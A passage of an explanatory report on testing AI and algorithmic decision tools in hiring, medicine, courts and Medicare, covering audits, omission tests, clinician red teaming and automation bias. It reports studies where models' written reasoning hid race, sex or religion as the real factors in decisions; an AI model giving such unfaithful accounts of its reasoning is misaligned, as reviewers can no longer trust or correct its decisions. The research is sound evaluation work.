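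The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether these conditions apply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, decided that it did not cover them or used no such tool.

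Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit report contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in that study contained 386 ratios, about 30 each. If each of 30 ratios independently has a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 per cent of reports will contain at least one that does.

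Missing data make the published ratios much less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the tool in the example also advances 104 of 400 Hispanic applicants, a ratio of 0.87. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all 50 were Hispanic and unsuccessful, the true ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues made the same worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same racial and sex make-up as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

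Some audits reveal little about the employer that posts them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the one that posted the audit. Auditors may use test data when real data are scarce, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

City officials caught few of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department.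 The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The audits may become harder to carry out. Their racial categories come from an annual workforce report that large companies file with the EEOC, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission has voted to end the report. Companies that no longer have to count their workers by race may also stop asking applicants their race.

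### Small groups, biased records and hidden combinations

Even a large study can include very few people from a particular group. Michigan's part of the Epic study had 1,345 patients with sepsis, but only 32 of them were Asian. Suppose the model caught 19 of the 32, or 59 per cent. The margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 32) = 0.17*

so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 42 to 76 per cent. For the 1,078 White patients with sepsis, the margin would be about 3 points. Pooling the four health systems brings the number of Asian patients to 198 and the margin down to about 7 points, but it also mixes hospitals where the model performs differently. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but it often means that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants don't appear at all.

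More data will not reveal a model's bias if the recorded outcomes share it. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors recognise 90 cases in the first group and 70 in the second. The model flags 63 of the 90 and 49 of the 70, but none of the patients doctors missed. Its sensitivity appears to be 70 per cent in both groups, but across all the patients with sepsis it is 63 per cent in the first and 49 per cent in the second. To find this gap, the hospital needs evidence that does not depend on the original doctors' decisions, such as an independent review of a random sample of records that includes untreated patients.

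Averages can also hide a problem that affects a combination of groups. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of cases among Black men and White women, but only 50 per cent among Black women and White men. If the four groups are the same size, its sensitivity is 70 per cent for men, for women, for Black patients and for White patients. Wong and colleagues checked the Epic model separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences, but their check could miss such a pattern. In the New York audits, every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. These audits would not detect a disadvantage specific to older Black women, because the law does not cover age.

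When testers compare every combination of groups, many combinations have too few patients for a precise estimate. Michigan had 137 Black patients with sepsis. If 40 per cent were women, as among its sepsis patients overall, and half of those women were older, there would be about 27 older Black women, and the margin of error on the model's sensitivity would be about 18 percentage points. A hospital can collect several years of data, or choose in advance a few combinations where it has reason to expect errors. For language models, testers can also write as many counterfactual cases about older Black women as needed, although those cases show only whether the advice changes.

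## How do testers find assumptions that nobody thought to check?

Swapping "man" for "woman", or comparing errors between two hospitals, only tests a suspicion somebody already has. Few people would think to check whether a discharge program assumes patients own a car. To find such assumptions, testers can examine what the system predicts, remove or add facts, question the model, look at its internal workings, or ask experts to try to make it fail. Most of these methods only produce suspected assumptions, which the tester can then confirm with counterfactual tests or error counts.

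### The target audit

A target audit compares what a decision is about with what the developer trained the system to predict. It needs no access to the software and can often be done in a day:

1. Write one sentence describing what the people making the decision want to know.
2. Write another describing the outcome the developer used in training, and how the records define it.
3. List the ways in which a person could have one without the other.
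4. Ask which groups those people are likely to belong to.
5. Look for a second measure that shows how often this happens.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will get into difficulty after going home, so that a nurse can phone them. Its software predicts which patients will return to the same hospital as inpatients within 30 days:

| What happens to the patient | In difficulty? | Counts as a return? |
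|---|---|---|
| Dies at home on day 12 | Yes | No |
| Goes to a different hospital | Yes | No |
| Gets worse but can't afford to come back | Yes | No |
| Comes back for planned chemotherapy | No | Yes |

In the first three cases, the records make a patient in trouble look safe. The third would mostly affect poor patients, much as the care-management programme disadvantaged Black patients by predicting cost. To find out how common these cases are, the hospital could phone 100 randomly chosen patients with low scores a month after they went home.

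The same exercise works for courts. A bail tool may predict "failure to appear", and the records behind it may not distinguish a defendant who fled the country from one who was in hospital on the morning of the hearing.

An audit like this depends on the developer disclosing the training outcome, which only some rules require. It also works less well for language models, which have no single target, though their training can still favour certain habits. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, argue that this training tends to reward direct answers, making a model less likely to stop and ask a question.

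### The omission test

In an omission test, the tester removes a fact that a professional would ask for and records what the model does without it:

1. Ask a professional which facts they would need before answering.
2. Write a complete question and check that changing one of those facts changes the correct answer.
3. Remove that fact and run the question several times.
4. Record whether the model asks for the fact, states what it is assuming, or silently fills it in.
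5. Run the complete question too, to see whether the model asks for things it doesn't need.

Here is how this could work for one medical and one legal question:

| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Question | My son has a temperature of 38.5 and is drinking well. Can this wait until Monday? | My employer dismissed me four weeks ago. How long do I have to challenge it? |
| Missing fact | The boy's age | The country |
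| Why it matters | A six-year-old can usually wait, but a six-week-old needs a doctor today | The usual three-week limit in Germany has passed, but the limit in Great Britain has not |
| Model asks | How old is he? | Where did you work? |
| Model states a default | If he is older than three months, it can usually wait | In Great Britain, you still have time |
| Model fills it in silently | Yes, keep him comfortable and give him fluids | You still have time |

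A tester can leave a field in a risk score blank, such as a blood test result, and see whether the program warns the user or silently inserts a normal value.

### How often do models ask?

Models rarely ask for missing information unless someone tells them to. Zhang and colleagues took 250 complete questions that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed details and signs of what the user wanted. Seven models then asked a question in 1.2 to 10.8 per cent of cases, with GPT-5.4 the highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.6 per cent. The questions were general, not specifically medical or legal. The researchers sorted replies only into "ask" or "answer", so an answer that stated its assumption was counted the same as one that didn't.

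Models performed much better on a medical test that did give such credit. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A model passed if it asked a question, pointed out the gap or expressed suitable uncertainty. When models from other companies graded the answers, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer anyway in 8 per cent of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 30 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33 per cent.

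Those figures may be too low, because the AI graders were more lenient than clinicians. In a sample of 50 answers, the four AI graders passed between 66 and 84 per cent, while two independent clinicians passed 52 and 70 per cent. GPT-5.5 also graded 14 per cent of its own answers as overconfident, less than half the rate the other graders found. A deployer should therefore ask a professional to grade at least a sample of the answers.

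Cutting messages in half is also a crude way to remove a fact. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 could still be answered. Of the 33, 24 were cut in the middle of a word, which makes it obvious that something is missing. Real users give no such clue when they omit a fact, so removing one chosen fact and rewriting the sentence gives a more realistic test.

In legal questions, the missing fact is often the country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models with 60 short prompts in English and Chinese that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Without added instructions, American models answered 29 per cent of the English prompts with American rules alone, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single direct answer, all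 seven models together used American rules in 74.5 per cent of their English answers and China's rules in 53.3 per cent of their Chinese answers.

A deployer that tells its chatbot to be brief and direct may therefore remove the warning that would have exposed the assumption. The language effect also matters because people often ask in the language they know best. For example, a Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance could get China's rules.

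### Missing several facts, and asking too much

Real questions often lack more than one fact, and models tend to stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds, with models requesting one piece of information at a time. The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the third, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall.

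Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions helps, but it also produces needless ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave such an instruction to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, it asked for clarification on 47 per cent of the vaguest questions, up from 2 per cent, but also on 43 per cent of the complete questions, up from 1.6 per cent. Special training worked much better, with rates of 91 per cent for the vaguest questions and 5 per cent for complete ones, but few deployers can train a model themselves.

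Models also differ in when they ask for more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three models the records of 50 invented patients, each at four levels of completeness. In 137 of the 200 cases, the models disagreed about whether to make a diagnosis, ask for more or refer the patient to a doctor. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases where it already had the whole record. A hospital that switches models should therefore repeat its omission tests.

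Testers should also record what the model asks, since its question may not address the hidden assumption. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test case in which a goat injures two farmhands, and the user mentions neither the state nor the goat's owner. A model could sensibly ask how badly the farmhands were hurt and still apply the wrong state's law to the wrong person.

### The irrelevant-detail test

The opposite test adds facts that should make no difference. The tester starts with a complete case, measures the noise floor, adds one or more of these facts, and checks whether the output changes by more than the noise. This can reveal an association that nobody would have guessed, such as one between public transport and mental illness.

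In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) ran a large test of this kind on language models' scores for patients' risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 baseline features such as diagnosis, age and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 other details in batches of five, including eye color, favorite season and whether the patient liked chocolate. Four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, which produced 44,000 scores.

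For each patient, the researchers measured how far the average score moved from the score without extra details. This distance grew significantly as they added details in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in 8 after the study's correction for multiple comparisons. The effect was significant under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini but under only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was no longer significant after the correction. The study's abstract reports an effect for all models and prompts, which is more than these results support.

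The first five details caused the largest shift, but some of that may be noise. The researchers measured distance without regard to direction, so random rises and falls don't cancel out. If a model's scores for the same patient vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two averages of five runs each will differ by about 2.5 points on average, even if nothing about the patient has changed. A tester who has measured this noise floor can avoid mistaking noise for a real shift.

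The models also explained how much each detail had contributed to the score. Some counted being bilingual or donating blood in a patient's favor, and one response added risk for having a driver's license. These explanations may not reflect what affected the score, but they give a tester specific details to test one at a time.

Choosing details that are truly irrelevant is difficult. The list of irrelevant details in this study included exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably consider. If a score changes when the tester adds such a detail, the model may be right to change it. A professional should approve the list before the test begins.

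### Asking the model what it assumed

The easiest method is to ask the model. Fialkow suggests asking it five questions after any serious answer, including "What single fact, if wrong or incomplete, would change this conclusion?" In the example of the boy with a fever, a good reply would mention his age, and the parent would know at once whether the answer applied.

A follow-up request may bring out caution that the first answer lacked. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but could not prove a cause. The models pointed out this limit in at least 91.7 per cent of answers to academic requests, but in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent of answers to requests for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to between 71 and 100 per cent.

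The models could evidently recognise the problem but often didn't mention it when giving advice. But Okumura's follow-up pointed them to it. A user who doesn't know what is wrong can only ask a general question, which may work less well. The reply is also new text, not a record of how the model produced its first answer, so it may list reasonable assumptions that had no effect on that answer and leave out one that did.

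### Factors that the model leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models résumés and realistic hiring details, such as a description of the employer's culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part.

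Karvonen and Marks already suspected that race and sex might affect decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for features to test. A language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might matter. Other models then wrote two versions of many applications, one with a proposed feature and one without it, and the researchers compared the tested model's decisions on each pair. They kept a feature only if it changed decisions significantly and the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

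They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and the hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Many involved sex or race, again in favor of women and minorities, but some were less expected. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it.

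Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it judged the applicant's debts too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation, read alone, would have seemed like a plausible financial argument. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

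These were mostly 2025 models, and the later audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial or sex differences in hiring, so the effects may be smaller now. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to follow 40 biases, their method missed six, and it can't find a feature that no person or machine proposes. A hidden effect also isn't necessarily unfair, since a lender might have good reasons to care about some unmentioned details.

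A model that mentions race may still be affected by it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely backgrounds, so the search excluded many features that still influenced its decisions. Testers can find problems by reading a model's reasoning, but finding none there is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for assumptions in a model's internal calculations. A language model represents each fragment of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in many stages. To find a signal for race, researchers give the model many pairs of texts that differ only in the person's race and average the differences between the resulting numbers. This gives a direction, a combination of numbers that tends to rise for one group and fall for the other.

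They can then suppress the signal. If its average value is 3 for Black applicants and −1 for White ones, setting it to the midpoint, 1, for every applicant removes that difference and leaves most other information unchanged. Karvonen and Marks used a method like this on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. It usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Written instructions not to discriminate were much less reliable.

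Internal signals can also reveal associations that a tester did not suspect. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace found a signal in Gemma 2 models that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration". Strengthening it made the model rate patients as more likely to become belligerent. Suppressing it reduced bias in simple tasks but worked less well in realistic clinical ones.

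Few hospitals or law firms can use these methods. Most use models such as GPT or Claude through an online service that returns only text, and even with an open model they would need specialist engineers. Suppressing a signal can also do harm, because a model that can't use a patient's sex may omit the pregnancy test before a scan.

### Panels of experts

Clinicians and lawyers know where their own cases tend to go wrong, so they can find failures that a prepared list of tests would miss. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, they try to make a system fail. An organiser gives them realistic tasks, lets them write whatever they like, and saves every prompt, answer and setting. Other professionals then review the answers, and the organiser turns each confirmed failure into a repeatable test.

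In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Crystal Chang, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues describe an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran the prompts on three versions of ChatGPT and later on GPT-4o. Medically trained reviewers found 20.1 per cent of the 1,504 answers inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias.

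Doctors would meet bad answers at a different rate, because the participants were trying to provoke them and the models are now old. A more lasting finding is that 21.5 per cent of the prompts GPT-3.5 answered appropriately got inappropriate answers from newer versions. An update can introduce new failures even if the model improves overall, so it is worth rerunning the saved prompts after each one.

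A panel's findings also depend on who takes part. A group of hospital specialists may never think of patients who can't read their discharge letters, so the organiser should include a nurse, an interpreter or a patient.

### What a small team can do in a week

A team with one week should start with the target audit, because it takes almost no effort and can make the other tests unnecessary. If the team finds that the system predicts the wrong thing, it should ask for a different system before testing this one further.

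The team can spend Tuesday on the omission test, using about 20 questions from the organisation's own work. The team should also ask the model what it assumed in each answer and add any new suggestions to the list of suspected assumptions. Twenty questions are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. Even if none of the test answers silently fills in a missing fact, the model could still do this on as many as 14 per cent of similar questions.

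On Wednesday, three or four professionals can spend an afternoon trying to make the system fail. The team can run the irrelevant-detail test on Thursday, so that these professionals can first suggest details to add and reject any that might matter.

On Friday, the team uses counterfactual tests to confirm the most serious suspected assumptions and saves the test cases for the next update. Looking inside the model can wait, unless the team already runs an open model and has an engineer who knows how to do it.

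## Does a professional's review catch the model's mistakes?

No test finds every bad assumption, so most organisations also ask a professional to check the output before acting on it. In experiments, professionals who see AI advice usually become more accurate on average. But they also follow much of the wrong advice in cases they would have judged correctly alone, and the average can hide these errors.

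### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers give professionals a mixture of right and wrong outputs for cases with known answers. The wrong ones are either real mistakes by the system or errors the researchers wrote on purpose. In the most informative design, each professional answers alone before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers can then calculate two rates:

- When the professional was wrong and the AI right, how often did the professional switch?
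- When the professional was right and the AI wrong, how often did the professional keep the right answer?

A low first rate means under-reliance, and a low second rate means over-reliance. Someone who always copies the AI scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

Suppose a doctor judges 1,000 cases and is right in 700, while the AI is right in 900. In 260 cases only the AI is right, and in 60 only the doctor is. The hospital tries two ways of showing the AI's answer, one more persuasive than the other:

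| | No AI | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, of 260 | – | 180 | 220 |
| Right answers abandoned, of 60 | – | 30 | 45 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 85% | 87.5% |

The persuasive version gives the best overall accuracy and also misleads the doctor most often. In the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, the doctor's accuracy falls from 60 per cent to 30 and then to 15. If those cases mostly involve one kind of patient, such as people with incomplete records, the hospital has improved its average accuracy while becoming less accurate for those patients.

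### Doctors and an assistant that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

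Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Those 23 are 3 per cent of the 736 decisions, but the AI could mislead a doctor only when it was wrong and the doctor had been right. This happened 48 times, and in 17 of those cases (35 per cent) the doctor gave up the right answer. In the other six reversals the AI's answer was also correct, so something other than a wrong AI answer must have changed the doctor's mind.

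The doctors also relied on the AI too little. In the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 64 per cent of the time. The AI was right on about 86 per cent of the questions in the pool, so the doctors would probably have done slightly better by copying it every time.

Citations were closely linked to both kinds of mistake:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
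|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

*Results from Chanda and colleagues.*

A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The doctors did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that contained the fact, even though the researchers had asked them to do so.

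The link may be weaker than it looks. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The lower row also covers only 48 decisions. Because every doctor answered twice, some of the overall gain may come from seeing the question again.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Studies with planted errors show cause and effect more clearly, because the researchers control when the advice is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI and about 76 per cent with an ordinary AI model. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. One of the model's biases was to diagnose pneumonia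 in anyone aged 80 or over, the kind of embedded assumption a reviewer is supposed to catch.

Some of the clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, the highlights sometimes fell on areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. The highlights raised the clinicians' accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. The models were simpler than today's, but clinicians may well still have difficulty using such explanations.

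Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not prevent the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent overall, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with bad advice, scores on those cases would have been about 28 points lower.

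Experience gives some protection against a model's mistakes. In another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least and most experienced groups graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the least experienced and 46 per cent for the most experienced.

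Joint Activity Testing evaluates a new AI system by having people judge cases with and without it. The testers choose cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each kind separately. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the method's developers, describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated their concern about ten intensive-care patients from 1 to 10. Compared with working without the AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better when its predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

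Performance can be "120 per cent worse" because it is measured by how much higher people rate emergencies than other cases. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies 4 points higher on average. If they do 60 per cent better, the gap grows to 6.4 points. If they do 100 per cent worse, there is no gap, and if they do 120 per cent worse, they rate emergencies 0.8 points *lower* than other cases. The participants were mostly students, so experienced nurses might be better at resisting the AI's mistakes. But the AI struggled with some cases that people found easy on their own, and misleading predictions made people fail at those too.

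### What does a 7 per cent rate of automation bias mean?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

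In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI, which was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 errors are about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that an older review found in other medical fields. Yet the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average, so a laboratory that looked only at average error would have welcomed the AI and missed the crossings that gave reason to doubt it.

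The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the rate in the dermatology study is about 2 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when only the cases in which the AI could do harm are counted. A reader who sees a low rate of automation bias should therefore check which cases it was calculated from.

The pathology study also had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so some experts may have crossed the threshold simply because they judged the same image differently two weeks later.

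Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the average error in harmful switches from 19 to 28 percentage points, but did not make those switches more frequent. The experts also gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they were short of time, while those with more years in the profession gave it less weight.

### Why did AI work in Swedish breast screening?

The best evidence that professionals and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Of the cancers found at or between screenings, radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent at screening, and pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8 per cent. The AI group had no more false alarms, and in the interim results its radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers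 found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

The software in this trial mainly directed radiologists' attention. It gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms went to one radiologist and those with the highest scores went to two, so a radiologist reviewed even the low-scoring ones. In the Dratsch experiment, by contrast, the AI proposed the final grade.

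Sorting also helps because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Fewer than one screening mammogram in 100 shows a cancer. By gathering the suspicious mammograms, the AI gives radiologists a set in which cancer is less rare.

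The consequences of a mistake matter too. When a model wrongly marks a cancer, the worst result is further tests, which can correct the mistake before any treatment. Some of the cancers it misses are discovered later. A judge who relies on a wrong risk score has no further test to correct it before ruling, and no later discovery that reveals the mistake.

These are plausible reasons, but the trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show which feature mattered. It also didn't measure how often radiologists rejected a wrong score. The result supports this way of using AI in screening, but it is weak evidence about doctors who approve a chatbot's diagnosis.

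### Judges who see a risk score

The main courtroom experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and covered about 1,900 bail cases. In a randomly chosen part of them, the judge received a score and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool. In the rest, the judge had only the usual file. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the results with the method for hidden outcomes that D'Amour describes.

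Showing judges the tool's recommendation did not measurably improve their decisions about cash bail. Automatically following the tool would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. So the judges seem to have resisted some bad recommendations. But the study covered only one county and one simple tool, and an average effect near zero could include good and bad changes that cancelled out.

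A risk score can also reinforce a judge's own assumptions if the judge is free to interpret it. In a 2020 experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, 340 judges sentenced a fictional drug offender. Adding a risk assessment made jail more likely when the file described him as poor and less likely when it described him as well off.

Judges sometimes depart from a score because they disagree with its values. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's courts after the state introduced risk scores at sentencing. Youth raises a defendant's score because young people reoffend more often, but judges often treated it as a reason for mercy. Counting overrides would classify that leniency as under-reliance, although the judges may have understood the prediction. None of these studies gave judges deliberately wrong scores, so they don't show how often a judge would notice one.

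### Did reviewers reverse 58 per cent of an AI's refusals?

In January 2026, Medicare began a six-state pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies review requests for procedures such as steroid injections in the spine, and a clinician must review every refusal.

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 per cent of prior authorization requests to Cohere Health in Texas are approved on first submission, rising to 84 per cent after a doctor's review. Of 1,000 requests, 620 would be approved at first, and reviewers would then approve 220 of the other 380, or 58 per cent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve.

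The percentages come from press reports. PYMNTS credits them to Washington Post Intelligence, which published them months before the main official records came out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained those records by suing the agency that runs Medicare, and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026 and more than 800 in October, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The October records include warning letters to four of the six companies, but none to Cohere, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

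The 58 per cent would measure corrected AI errors only if the software had recommended refusal in all 380 cases. It may instead have passed on requests it could not confirm, without making a recommendation for the reviewer to reverse. Some of the requests probably lacked paperwork, since Cohere's chief medical officer expects more approvals as doctors learn what to send. If a doctor supplied a missing scan before the review, the reviewer decided on a different file from the one the software had.

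The figures don't show who was right either. The 620 quick approvals may include needless procedures, and the 160 final refusals may include patients who needed treatment. Because the rule requires human review only of refusals, a wrong approval could pass unreviewed. Measuring the quality of the review would require independent doctors to judge a random sample of all three groups without knowing the earlier decisions.

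Approval rates can also have little to do with AI. According to EFF, the Ohio company told Medicare before the launch that it would automatically approve every request because its software was not ready. Think Global Health reports an engineer's claim that government employees, not the contractors' systems, make the final decisions.

Requests that doctors never submit don't appear in the figures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study in which use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent in the pilot states relative to others, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Some of the missing procedures were probably unnecessary, but some patients may have gone without care they needed.

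The Texas figures suggest that the reviewers were not simply confirming refusals, even though the companies have a financial reason to refuse. EFF found that they earn money from requests they deny, unless the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. The pattern may differ elsewhere, as the company in Washington state refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

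Even a successful correction can come late. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a man in Washington whose back pain kept him at home. The programme refused his injection on 4 March. His provider appealed, and the programme approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

### Which remedies work?

A professional who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had first recorded their own findings. This happened whether the AI was right or wrong, so recording findings first reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but they still abandoned a correct answer in a third of the cases where the AI contradicted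 it.

In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. Neither did better than the AI alone, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues note in *AI Consilium* (2026). The AI scored 90 per cent, so most of its advice was worth taking. Judging first should help more when a system is often wrong, or when the reviewer has information the system lacks.

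**Explanations** have done little to help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. They barely helped against Jabbour's biased model, and annotations on the patient's data did not significantly change the effect of misleading predictions on the nursing students. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many contained errors. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer. An explanation is more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the age that the model assumed.

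**Showing error rates** can make over-reliance worse if professionals see only a single overall rate. In the example of the 1,000 cases, there are 320 in which the doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right. The AI is right in 260 of these and the doctor in 60. A doctor who knew only this would do best by always accepting the AI's answer, but would then give up all 60 of their own right answers. Rates for particular kinds of case are more useful. If the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with doctors about children, a doctor treating a child has a reason to keep their own answer.

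The evidence for **training** is mostly weak. In the Pakistani trial, doctors were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped a little. Practice with actual failures looks more promising. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic assistant. Students who had seen the assistant make mistakes during training checked its later advice more carefully, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

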